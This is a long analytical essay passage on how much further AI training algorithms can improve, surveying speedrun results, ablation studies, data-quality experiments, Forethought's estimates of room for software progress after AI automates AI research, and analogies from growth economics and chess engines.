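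The practical limit may be closer than a calculation based on peak speed suggests, possibly because a chip also spends time moving data. BestHub says that Recursive's 2.2-second improvement closed 18% of the gap to the hardware limit, which implies a limit of about 67 seconds. Any such limit applies only to one training recipe.

Start-up time will matter more as runs get shorter. Part of the measured time goes on loading data and preparing low-level code, regardless of the algorithm. If this took 5 of today's 80 seconds, no algorithm could make the run more than 16 times faster, even if it needed a thousandth of the operations. Gundlach therefore recommends counting operations and tokens instead, because run times could level off for reasons unrelated to learning.

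### One gain, several yearly rates

The contest's 31x gain over its first 22 months amounts to 6.5x a year. But Karpathy's 2024 program was close to the GPT-2 recipe of 2019, so the early entrants were adding five years of other people's research in a few months. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6x a year in operations, with model size and training data held fixed. This figure is more sensible for the field as a whole, because the faster rate mainly shows how quickly a motivated group can catch up.

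METR also cites two estimates of the total gain since 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707x reduction in training time on fixed hardware, while Gundlach estimates a reduction of about 75x in cost. Both estimate that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 in total. Faster execution of the same operations would therefore account for a further factor of 17 to 26 in Whitfill's estimate, but only 2 to 3 in Gundlach's.

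Gundlach based his factor on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and cost about $50,000 to train in 2019. Hardware has since become about ten times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy's 2024 reproduction used about a third of the operations, so it should have cost about $1,700. It cost $672, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for better use of the chips. Gundlach warns that the prices and the original amount of training could easily be off by a factor of four. Whitfill counts the switch to 16-bit arithmetic and faster attention code as improvements on a fixed machine. The gain both researchers describe is one-off, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

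### Gains that grow with the training run

All these figures come from small models, and larger ones may have gained more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

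They began with ablations, experiments that test one component at a time. In a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, they replaced each component with an older equivalent and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes since 2017 had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements combined, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to Transformers, gave a gain of 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying the individual gains.

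This shortfall matters for the argument about endless combinations. Techniques often overlap, presumably because they fix some of the same problems, so combining ten good ones can yield much less than ten times the improvement from one. The best combination may still be worth finding, but researchers can't work out its value by multiplying the gains reported in separate papers.

Even with generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100x. The researchers therefore tested whether some gains grow with the size of the training run. They compared LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, with Transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens directly. They trained both types at several sizes and subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss. The Transformer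 needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a remaining loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats.

They then extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale they use for 2023, and combined the result with their other estimates:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x |
| From an early rule for choosing model size to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x |
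| Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6x |
| Total | About 3,360x |

Under the early rule, which OpenAI published in 2020, developers spent most of any extra computation on larger models. The Chinchilla rule divides it equally between larger models and more text. Following the early rule wastes little computation in a small run and more in a large one. Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude of gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may be only about 20x, compared with 32x from a decade of hardware progress at the pace of Moore's law.

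The main weakness of the 352x estimate is how far it extrapolates. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Trained by the Chinchilla rule, it would use about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the scale to which the estimate applies. If a gain grows as a power of computation, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the result over that range by a factor of more than three. The size of the total gain is much less certain than its main sources. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the curves' exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

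The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. An older optimizer long seemed much worse for Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the difference. The calculation for the Chinchilla rule also assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, and for many models we don't know whether they were.

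Independent research on speech recognition offers some support, finding that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Estimates of the Transformer's advantage at around 10¹⁹ FLOP range from 20x to 50x, roughly comparable to the 77x that the extrapolation gives for the larger runs of 2017. It is reasonable to accept that the advantage grows with scale but doubt the precise figure for 2023.

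The speedrun contains little of this kind of progress. Its gains look similar for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the small ones. On a second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, entrants made most of their progress in a single step by adopting techniques from the smaller model's track. Developers of much larger Chinese models, such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, have also adopted Muon.

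The yearly rates also seem to agree well, but this is partly luck. Gundlach's experiments imply a gain of 1.58x a year at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the speedrun's rate is 1.6x, a match he finds suspiciously close. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the experiments account for a total gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77x. The experiments probably leave out some inventions, and some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only in the speedrun.

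### How much is better text?

The speedrun's rules also exclude better data, a major source of progress, because every entrant trains on the same text. To compare the contributions of data and models, Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a publicly documented training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

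Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model.

Patel and Han consider progress in recipes and progress in text mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But their compute savings overlap a good deal. The 2025 recipe with the 2025 text was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57x a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x would give 44x. The combined gain was about a third of that product, as in the ablations.

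Whether better data counts as a better algorithm depends on the task. Choosing other text breaks the rules if the task is to predict FineWeb after training on FineWeb, but it is part of the method if the task is to pass an exam. But selection can improve a fixed stock of text only by a limited amount, and most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web.

Gains from better data may also be smaller for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text. A large model needs a great deal of text, and strict selection would mean training it on the same pages many times. Most historical collections of web text are within a factor of three of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, according to a study that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, although that study claims a tenfold gain for its own collection. Easy multiple-choice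 tests also favour some kinds of text over others. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, program code and scientific papers, did badly in Patel and Han's comparison, probably because the tests reward ordinary web prose.

### Estimates of several-fold a year

Published estimates for leading models are usually higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that work out to roughly 3x to 4x a year, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is misleading because one of them measures running costs, which developers can cut through distillation. Epoch AI's essay adds that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

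One such assumption affects the 22,000x figure. Developers with the most computation also tend to use the best methods, so it is hard to separate the two effects in data on past models. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten. That would bring it close to the 3,360x from the experiments.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, into the effects of training computation, release date, developer and everything else. Between the first and last thirds of the period, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as increasing training computation 7.5x, or about 3.5x a year.

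Computation mattered far more for the best models, whose training runs had grown by a factor of nearly 5,000. In the regression, each tenfold increase in computation adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The growth in computation therefore added 2.9 on this scale, while shared progress added 0.7. The researchers attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation.

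The factor of 5,000 seems too high. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2, whose training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens. Multiplying that by 5,000 would put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the later Grok 4. If the true factor were 500, computation would still account for three quarters of the combined gain from computation and shared progress. The regression also assumes that extra computation is equally useful with old and new methods, so any gain from new methods that grows with scale may count as an effect of computation.

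The opposite holds for a fixed, modest score. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on the exam, after correcting for guessing, needed 50 times less computation at the end of the period than at the start. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by more than 40 times. Such differences are too large to come from training algorithms alone, and also reflect specialised data and distillation from larger models.

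### What would happen if computation stopped growing?

The table brings the yearly rates together. Each is an average over its period.

| Estimate | What stays the same | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, from the start of the contest | Text, chips, target loss | 2024–2026 | 6.5x |
| Speedrun, from GPT-2 | Model size, text | 2019–2026 | 1.6x |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
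| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.3x |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam score | 2023–2024 | 3.5x |

Part of the measured progress comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas, and it would stop at once if the largest runs stopped growing. For instance, the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs grow, even if nobody changes the method. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x.

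Discoveries would still bring gains during a freeze. At the 2023 scale, switching to Transformers would bring a 352x gain immediately. But the other changes in the experiments add less than 10x combined, which would be under 1.5x a year even if all of them had arrived in the six years after the Transformer. Patel and Han's experiments and the speedrun give similar rates for recent years. A freeze would therefore probably reduce the measured rate of progress in pre-training from around 3x a year to about 1.5x, and a 10x gain would take nearly six years instead of about two.

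This estimate could be too low. It leaves out most of what developers have learned about post-training since 2023. Another estimate equates the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, although these models also cost more to run. Another invention as important as the Transformer would raise the average sharply, and AI agents may soon find improvements faster than people do.

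It could also be too high, because researchers need computation to make discoveries. If nobody has enough computation to test an idea at the scale where it helps, its benefit may stay undiscovered, however much room for improvement remains.

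## How many orders of magnitude do published estimates leave?

Past gains don't show how much AI algorithms can still improve, but a few researchers have tried to estimate this directly. The most detailed attempt is by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's August 2025 essay on AI systems that improve AI software. They estimate that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has fully automated AI research. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

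They use "software" to mean every source of progress except extra computation, including training data and techniques for running a trained model. They assume some limit exists, because no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top human expert.

### From an automated researcher to a human lifetime

The estimate starts from a future AI system that could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that training this system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about four orders of magnitude (with a range of two to six) more than a human lifetime of learning, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

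That range is probably too narrow. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, give a gap of two to six orders of magnitude even if the training run is exactly 10²⁸ FLOP. If the run could be ten times smaller or larger, the gap is between one and seven.

An estimate that starts from full automation also leaves out the progress made before then. Davidson and Houlden add three orders of magnitude for a version of their model that begins with the AI of 2025, which brings the total to 9 to 19. Training efficiency has been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, and they allow for some extra progress from partly automated research.

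### Seven ways to beat the brain

The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from seven ways in which a learner might be more efficient than a human being.

| Possible improvement | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough training data for the brain's size | 10–100,000x | 1–5 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300x | 0.5–2.5 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3–100x | 0.5–2 |
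| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30x | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10x | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,300x to 90 trillion x | 3.9–14 |

The largest item is the argument that the brain is undertrained, because it has far more synapses than a few decades of experience can train. Another item is the time spent on relevant material. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study and has spent some of that time on poetry or history, while an AI system could study relevant material around the clock. A further item is the quality of the material, which could be much better than what people learn from and might eventually include demonstrations of superhuman work.

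The biological constraints include slow nerve signals and the brain's inability to share weights. For differences between people, Davidson and Houlden use a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning is equivalent to adding about 30 IQ points. Combining all the best mutations might add 100 points, which would then be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. They expect a better learning algorithm to exist because evolution searches blindly and sometimes keeps poor designs, such as a nerve in giraffes that loops down the neck and back up. The last item is teamwork, where people have to coordinate through language but copies of an AI system could exchange their internal states directly.

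The seven ranges multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10, because 14 seems extremely high to them and they may have counted some gains twice. An earlier version gave the upper end as 12, until a reader added up the ranges and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the limit at 10, so the reduction grew from two orders of magnitude to four without any new argument.

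### How solid are the multipliers?

Some double-counting is likely, because combining the best human genes would partly mean improving the brain's learning algorithm, which has its own multiplier. In the ablations of language models and in Patel and Han's tests of data and recipes, the combined gains were only about 70% as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the separate gains multiplied together. The same proportion would turn 14 orders of magnitude into about 10, which happens to match the limit that Davidson and Houlden chose. It would also turn 4 into less than 3, but they left the bottom of the range unchanged.

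The extremes are also less likely than the middle, because all seven gains would have to be at the same end of their ranges. If each gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the seven are independent, the total averages about 9 orders of magnitude and has a 90% chance of being between roughly 6.6 and 11.2. Besides removing an unlikely extreme, lowering the top to 10 moves the middle of the range from 9 to 7.

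Some of the seven gains don't come from doing the same task more efficiently. Leaving out poetry and history produces a narrower expert, so part of that saving comes from the system being able to do less. Better communication helps a group of finished systems but doesn't reduce the computation needed to train each one. If another AI system produces the demonstrations of superhuman work, its computation belongs in the total, as it does with distillation.

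The bottom of the range depends on a default value of 3x. Six of the seven items have ranges that start there, and together those six supply nearly three of the four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden justify 3x for only one of the six, the item on relevant material. Their reason is that studying 24 hours a day gives three times as much study as eight. For the other five, they explain why the gain might exist, but not why it must be at least threefold. Allowing for no gain from any of the seven items would lower the bottom of the range to zero orders of magnitude, meaning that human learning might already be about as efficient as learning can be.

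Readers of the essay have mostly objected to the upper end of the range. One asked why better teaching material couldn't improve learning by 3,000 or three million times instead of at most 300, since known physical limits hardly constrain the number. He also worried that a formal model would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that he had asked various people how a learner might improve on the brain and had them guess the size of each gain, then asked others to review the results. He agreed that the real uncertainty is much larger than the model's range, and that it would be fair to use a much wider range and give more weight to dramatic outcomes. He explained that the multiplier for a better learning algorithm covers every improvement not listed elsewhere and is especially poorly grounded.

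Davidson still thought the exercise was informative, because the interviews might have turned up no large advantages over the brain but turned up several. That reasonably supports the claim that there is room to improve on the brain. It is much weaker support for any particular number, since people who can imagine an improvement can't necessarily judge its size.

No measured gain in AI training efficiency has reached even the low estimate of six orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cite research by Epoch AI that found a gain of two orders of magnitude in three years for GPT-2, and did not find a much larger gain over any period. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. The estimates for language models from 2012 to 2023 reach 3.5 to 4.3 orders of magnitude.

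However, these are all reductions in the resources needed for a fixed result, and there may be more room to improve results with fixed resources. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson accepted that it weakened the historical objection. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that this was a favourable example. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude would come on top of what evolution achieved.

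### Why the estimate has to mean room upward

Davidson and Houlden interpret their figures as room upward, meaning how much more capable a system could become with the same computation. The top figure would be absurd as an estimate of room downward, meaning how much less computation the same capability could require. Ten orders of magnitude below 10²⁴ FLOP is 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of a second of brain activity at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training a network with a billion parameters takes about six billion operations per token, so 10¹⁴ FLOP would cover about 17,000 tokens, or some forty pages of text. Forty pages could not turn such a network into an expert scientist unless it already contained nearly everything the expert knows. Even a reduction of four orders of magnitude would compress thirty years of learning into the equivalent of 28 hours of brain activity.

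The top figure implies that the best possible learner could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what a human-like learner would need 10³⁴ FLOP to do. No known fact rules this out, but it's very hard to test because nobody knows what a human-like learner could do with 10³⁴ FLOP.

The size of the gain also depends on the method used as a baseline. Davidson gives the example of a new approach to AI in which each doubling of computation improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. This approach could bring more than ten orders of magnitude of progress when measured by how much computation today's methods would need to match it, but might bring only a couple when measured by its own scaling.

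The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude mixes the two directions. The gap between 10²⁸ and 10²⁴ FLOP measures the compute saved in reaching the same abilities, as does the calculation behind the undertrained-brain argument. Such savings can validly be added to upward gains only if each gain is the same factor at every scale, and some of the largest known gains depend on scale.

### What a ceiling does to modelled progress

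Davidson and Houlden use their estimate in a model of AI systems that do AI research with a fixed supply of computation. Better software makes these systems more productive researchers, so they improve the software further. The model's key parameter is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Their median estimate is that r starts at 1.2.

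If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, the model lowers r by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress begins to slow when r falls below 1. If r starts at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, or after about 1.8 of 11 orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden warn that this assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of its limit, or they might collapse much earlier, perhaps because further gains require experiments too large for the available computation.

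The table shows the results of the model's equations for the first year after full automation. The other parameters are set to their median values, including an initial eightfold speed-up of software progress. One year of progress corresponds to one order of magnitude of effective compute.

| Distance to the ceiling | How r changes | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 OOMs | Stays at 1.2 until the ceiling | 11 years' worth |
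| 11 OOMs | Falls steadily to zero at the ceiling | 4.3 years' worth |
| 11 OOMs | Falls three times as fast | 2.5 years' worth |
| 6 OOMs | Falls steadily to zero at the ceiling | 3.3 years' worth |
| 16 OOMs | Falls steadily to zero at the ceiling | 5.1 years' worth |

In the first case, software reaches the ceiling after about ten and a half months. Moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude adds less than two years' worth of progress, while changing how r falls makes a difference of more than eight years' worth. So even an exact figure for the ceiling would help little in predicting the first year.

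The ceiling matters more for extreme outcomes. Davidson and Houlden draw all the parameters at random from their ranges and find a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% that they produce at least ten. Davidson later reran the model after raising the upper limit on improvement beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress hardly changed, but the chance of ten rose by about ten percentage points. Thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, or an entirely new approach to AI.

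*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that it is harder for such feedback loops to produce infinite growth in finite time than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a definite date, and much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes. If this is right, software would approach the same ceiling more slowly.

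### Other estimates of the distance

Forethought's March 2025 research note estimates about 12 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15. This is the sum of two figures. Training a hypothetical GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP would take five orders of magnitude more compute than a human lifetime, and Davidson and Houlden estimated that a learner could surpass the brain by another 4 to 10. Since the second figure is theirs, the note isn't independent evidence of how far a learner could surpass the brain. The note's larger totals, from 18 to 32 orders of magnitude, also include better chips and more of them.

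MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same hypothetical GPT-6 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think the upper bound on efficiency is probably far beyond the human brain, and suggest that for most tasks the best algorithms would be much more than ten times as efficient, which makes tenfold a lower bound. They also give two scenarios for the total improvement in algorithms over the next ten years, 1,000x and a billionfold. The billionfold scenario assumes that AI systems speed up research, and it requires at least nine orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

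MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that progress may level off well before it reaches the ceiling. If every doubling on the way to the ceiling is equally likely to be the last, progress will on average stop about halfway. With a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away, the expected progress would be about six.

Some forecasts imply a minimum amount of room for improvement without estimating the limit. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, to about ten years of progress in 13 months. For that to happen, algorithms would need room to improve by about ten orders of magnitude, minus whatever growth in computation contributes.

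Cunningham and colleagues consider limits on parts of the training process. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that stage needed no computation at all, training as a whole would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such bottlenecks, and low ceilings on individual components, could cause spurts of rapid progress that then stall. They also note that measured capabilities have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation over many orders of magnitude. This trend is some evidence against a nearby ceiling on capabilities, though a distant ceiling might not have affected it yet.

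### The case for little room

Some researchers expect far less. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Their forecast is about how long the acceleration would last, so the ceiling could still be far away. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if r starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, the first year brings only about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and every further doubling takes longer. Davidson and Houlden give a 40% chance that r starts below 1.

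There are good reasons to expect low returns. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computation. The AI researchers in the model would have to manage without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that, for progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to increase research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they call this a very rough calculation and think the figure has been rising. If returns stay low, researchers may never find most of the improvements that are possible in principle.

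Sceptics can also dispute the ceiling. Jacob Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to several physical limits, expects some improvement on its learning algorithm but not many orders of magnitude. Without the seven multipliers, Davidson and Houlden's method leaves only the two to six orders of magnitude between their automated researcher and the brain. That gap shrinks to one order of magnitude if training the researcher takes 10²⁷ FLOP and matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Each of these assumptions is defensible, but an estimate this low requires all of them to hold. The highest estimates similarly require several optimistic assumptions to hold together.

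| Source | Quantity | Direction | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, August 2025 | From an automated AI researcher to human learning | Downward | 2–6 OOMs | Assumed training run, estimates of brain computation |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Beyond human learning | Upward | 4–10 OOMs | Interviews and judgement |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Total after full automation | Mixed, used as upward | 6–16 OOMs | Sum of the two ranges above |
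| Forethought, August 2025 | Total from the AI of 2025 | Mixed, used as upward | 9–19 OOMs | Three OOMs added for earlier progress |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Total from a hypothetical GPT-6 | Mixed, used as upward | About 12 OOMs | Gap of 5 OOMs plus the same 4–10 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | From a hypothetical GPT-6 to human learning | Downward | 5 OOMs | Assumed training run, estimate of brain computation |
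| Cunningham and colleagues | One kernel running at 50% efficiency | Downward | 0.3 OOMs | Cannot exceed 100% |
| Erdil and Barnett, as Forethought reports | Length of a software intelligence explosion | Not a ceiling | At most about 1 OOM | Forecast |

Every figure in the table that extends beyond the brain relies on the same seven multipliers, so the agreement between the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude and the middle of the 6 to 16 range is not evidence that either is right. An independent estimate would need a different method, such as measuring how the gains from new techniques change as training runs grow.

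## Does a ceiling on each task put a ceiling on progress?

Every limit on efficiency or performance applies to a particular task. People who expect open-ended progress can accept these limits and still argue that new ideas also create new tasks. On this view, progress on each task follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near its limit. If new curves keep starting as old ones flatten, overall progress can continue.

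### Steamships and sailing ships

*Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young, 1993) builds this idea into a model of economic growth. It assumes that workers can learn only a finite amount about making any one product, so continued growth requires new products. Practice with existing products doesn't reliably lead to new ones. For millennia, Europeans used a harness that pressed on their horses' throats and choked them, until the Avars brought a far better one in the sixth century.

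New technologies also tend to start out worse than the ones they replace. Steamships dominated short routes by 1850, but on long voyages their fouled iron hulls and heavy loads of coal made them slower and more expensive than sailing ships. Steamships didn't dominate all routes until the mid-1880s.

Young's model arranges products along a line in order of sophistication, s. Once workers have learned everything about a product, making one unit takes a × e^−s units of labour, where a is a constant. If they have mastered products only up to T, a more advanced one takes a × e^−T × e^(s−T). A product one step beyond T therefore needs 2.7 times as much labour as the best mature product at first, but 63% less than that product once workers have mastered it.

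Either invention or learning can hold back growth in this model. If markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents anything, so learning runs out and growth stops. If markets are very large or invention is cheap, inventors get ahead of what workers have learned to make. The economy then grows only as fast as workers learn, so subsidising invention doesn't raise the long-run growth rate.

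Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) describe a similar turnover among firms. Established firms improve their technologies until they run out of ideas and exit, which makes way for entrants whose technologies still have room for improvement. Long-run growth is constant even though each technology gets harder to improve. For example, maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to research cited in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025).

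Growth is endless in Young's model partly because the line of products never ends, and each product can eventually provide the same benefit with less labour than the one before it. The model shows that growth can be endless even if each product has a limit, but it doesn't show that the real world has such a line of products.

### How fast new tasks must arrive

Total progress depends on the value of new tasks. Suppose one new task appears every year, methods reach its ceiling within that year, and the first task is worth one unit of value. The table shows the total value under three assumptions about later tasks.

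| Value of each new task | Total after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 6.5 | 9.9 | Just under 10 |
| Same as the last | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% more than the last | 16 | 1,164 | About 138,000 |

In the first row, new tasks arrive forever but the total never reaches 10. In the second, the total grows without limit, but its growth rate falls from 10% in the eleventh year to 1% in the 101st. Exponential growth lasts only in the third row. Equally valuable tasks would have the same effect if the number arriving rose by 10% a year.

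Longer waits between tasks can undo this. If each task is worth 10% more than the last but also takes 10% longer to arrive, the total grows by only one unit a year on average. The rapid growth in possible combinations that Weitzman and Jones describe makes it plausible that there will always be another task to try, but it doesn't determine how long it takes to find a valuable one.

Improvements may also multiply rather than add. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) treats AI capability as the product of several S-curves, such as one for pre-trained models and another for training them to reason. The paper proves that if the curves bend at evenly spaced times, capability grows exponentially before the first bend, more slowly after each further bend, and hardly at all after the last.

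This is because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each curve grows at nearly its full rate until it bends, and then at a rate close to zero. With five equally steep curves, every bend removes about a fifth of the original growth rate. To keep the rate constant, a new curve has to start rising whenever an old one bends. Ge and colleagues therefore conclude that exponential progress would end if breakthroughs stopped, although they don't claim to know when that will happen.

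Progress may stall even when better technologies are available. Jovanovic and Nyarko, in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, model a producer who loses some expertise with each switch to a new technology, which can keep the producer from switching at all. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun face a milder version of this problem, because a new component has to beat one that others have tuned for months.

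### Checkers and chess

Games have clear rules and results, which makes their ceilings easier to see. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Dozens of computers worked on the game almost continuously from 1989, and *Checkers is solved* (2007) reported that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No future program can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent, but it might still choose its moves with less computation or set more traps for opponents who make mistakes.

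Chess must also have a perfect strategy, because the game is finite, but nobody can compute it. Chess programs, called engines, have therefore kept improving. Players measure strength in Elo points, where a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The developers of Stockfish, the leading engine, test each major version against the one before.

| Version | Year | Gain over previous version |
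|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 2023 | Up to 50 points |
| Stockfish 17 | 2024 | Up to 46 points |
| Stockfish 18 | 2026 | Up to 46 points |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | Up to 44 points |

The gains have barely shrunk, and an independent test supports this. NCM (2025), a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, played the version of 2 September 2025 against Stockfish 15 in 20,000 games. The newer version won 8,183, lost 2,260 and drew the rest, which puts it 106 Elo points ahead.

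However, matches between versions of one engine exaggerate progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a gain of 631 points between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, in the developers' own tests. On a rating list that covers many engines, the gain was only 379. The same post found that the older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, which works out to an improvement of 1.54x a year. The test used very fast games, so the factor could differ for slow ones.

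Frequent draws nevertheless suggest that results among the top engines are close to a ceiling. A user on Lichess, a chess site, commented that an engine has to be more than 200 rating points weaker than Stockfish before it loses even occasionally from a balanced position with three minutes per move. An engine 200 points weaker would normally score only 24%. The comment is weak evidence by itself, but testers have adapted to the same problem by starting games from lopsided positions, where one side already has an advantage and good play is more likely to decide the result. Even from such positions, the engine tester Stefan Pohl found that a January 2025 version of Stockfish drew 48.7% of its 16,000 games against other top engines.

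Playing from lopsided openings is in effect a small new task. It restores room for improvement that had nearly disappeared from the ordinary game, and most of the measured gains depend on it. It is unclear how much those gains matter, since a player who always starts from the normal position may never notice them.

Endgames are another part of chess where the ceiling seems close. Tables give the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. *Useful data*, a page of test results for Stockfish, reports that these tables added about 16 points to versions 7 to 11, 2.7 points to version 15 and nothing measurable to version 17.1. The newest engines apparently play these endings almost as well without the tables, though the time spent looking up positions may hide a small benefit.

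The computation needed for good chess has kept falling too. Stockfish's developers say version 17 can analyse a game at least six times as fast as version 14 with roughly the same quality. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Stockfish running on a home computer from 1994 could match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### How much value fits into a universe?

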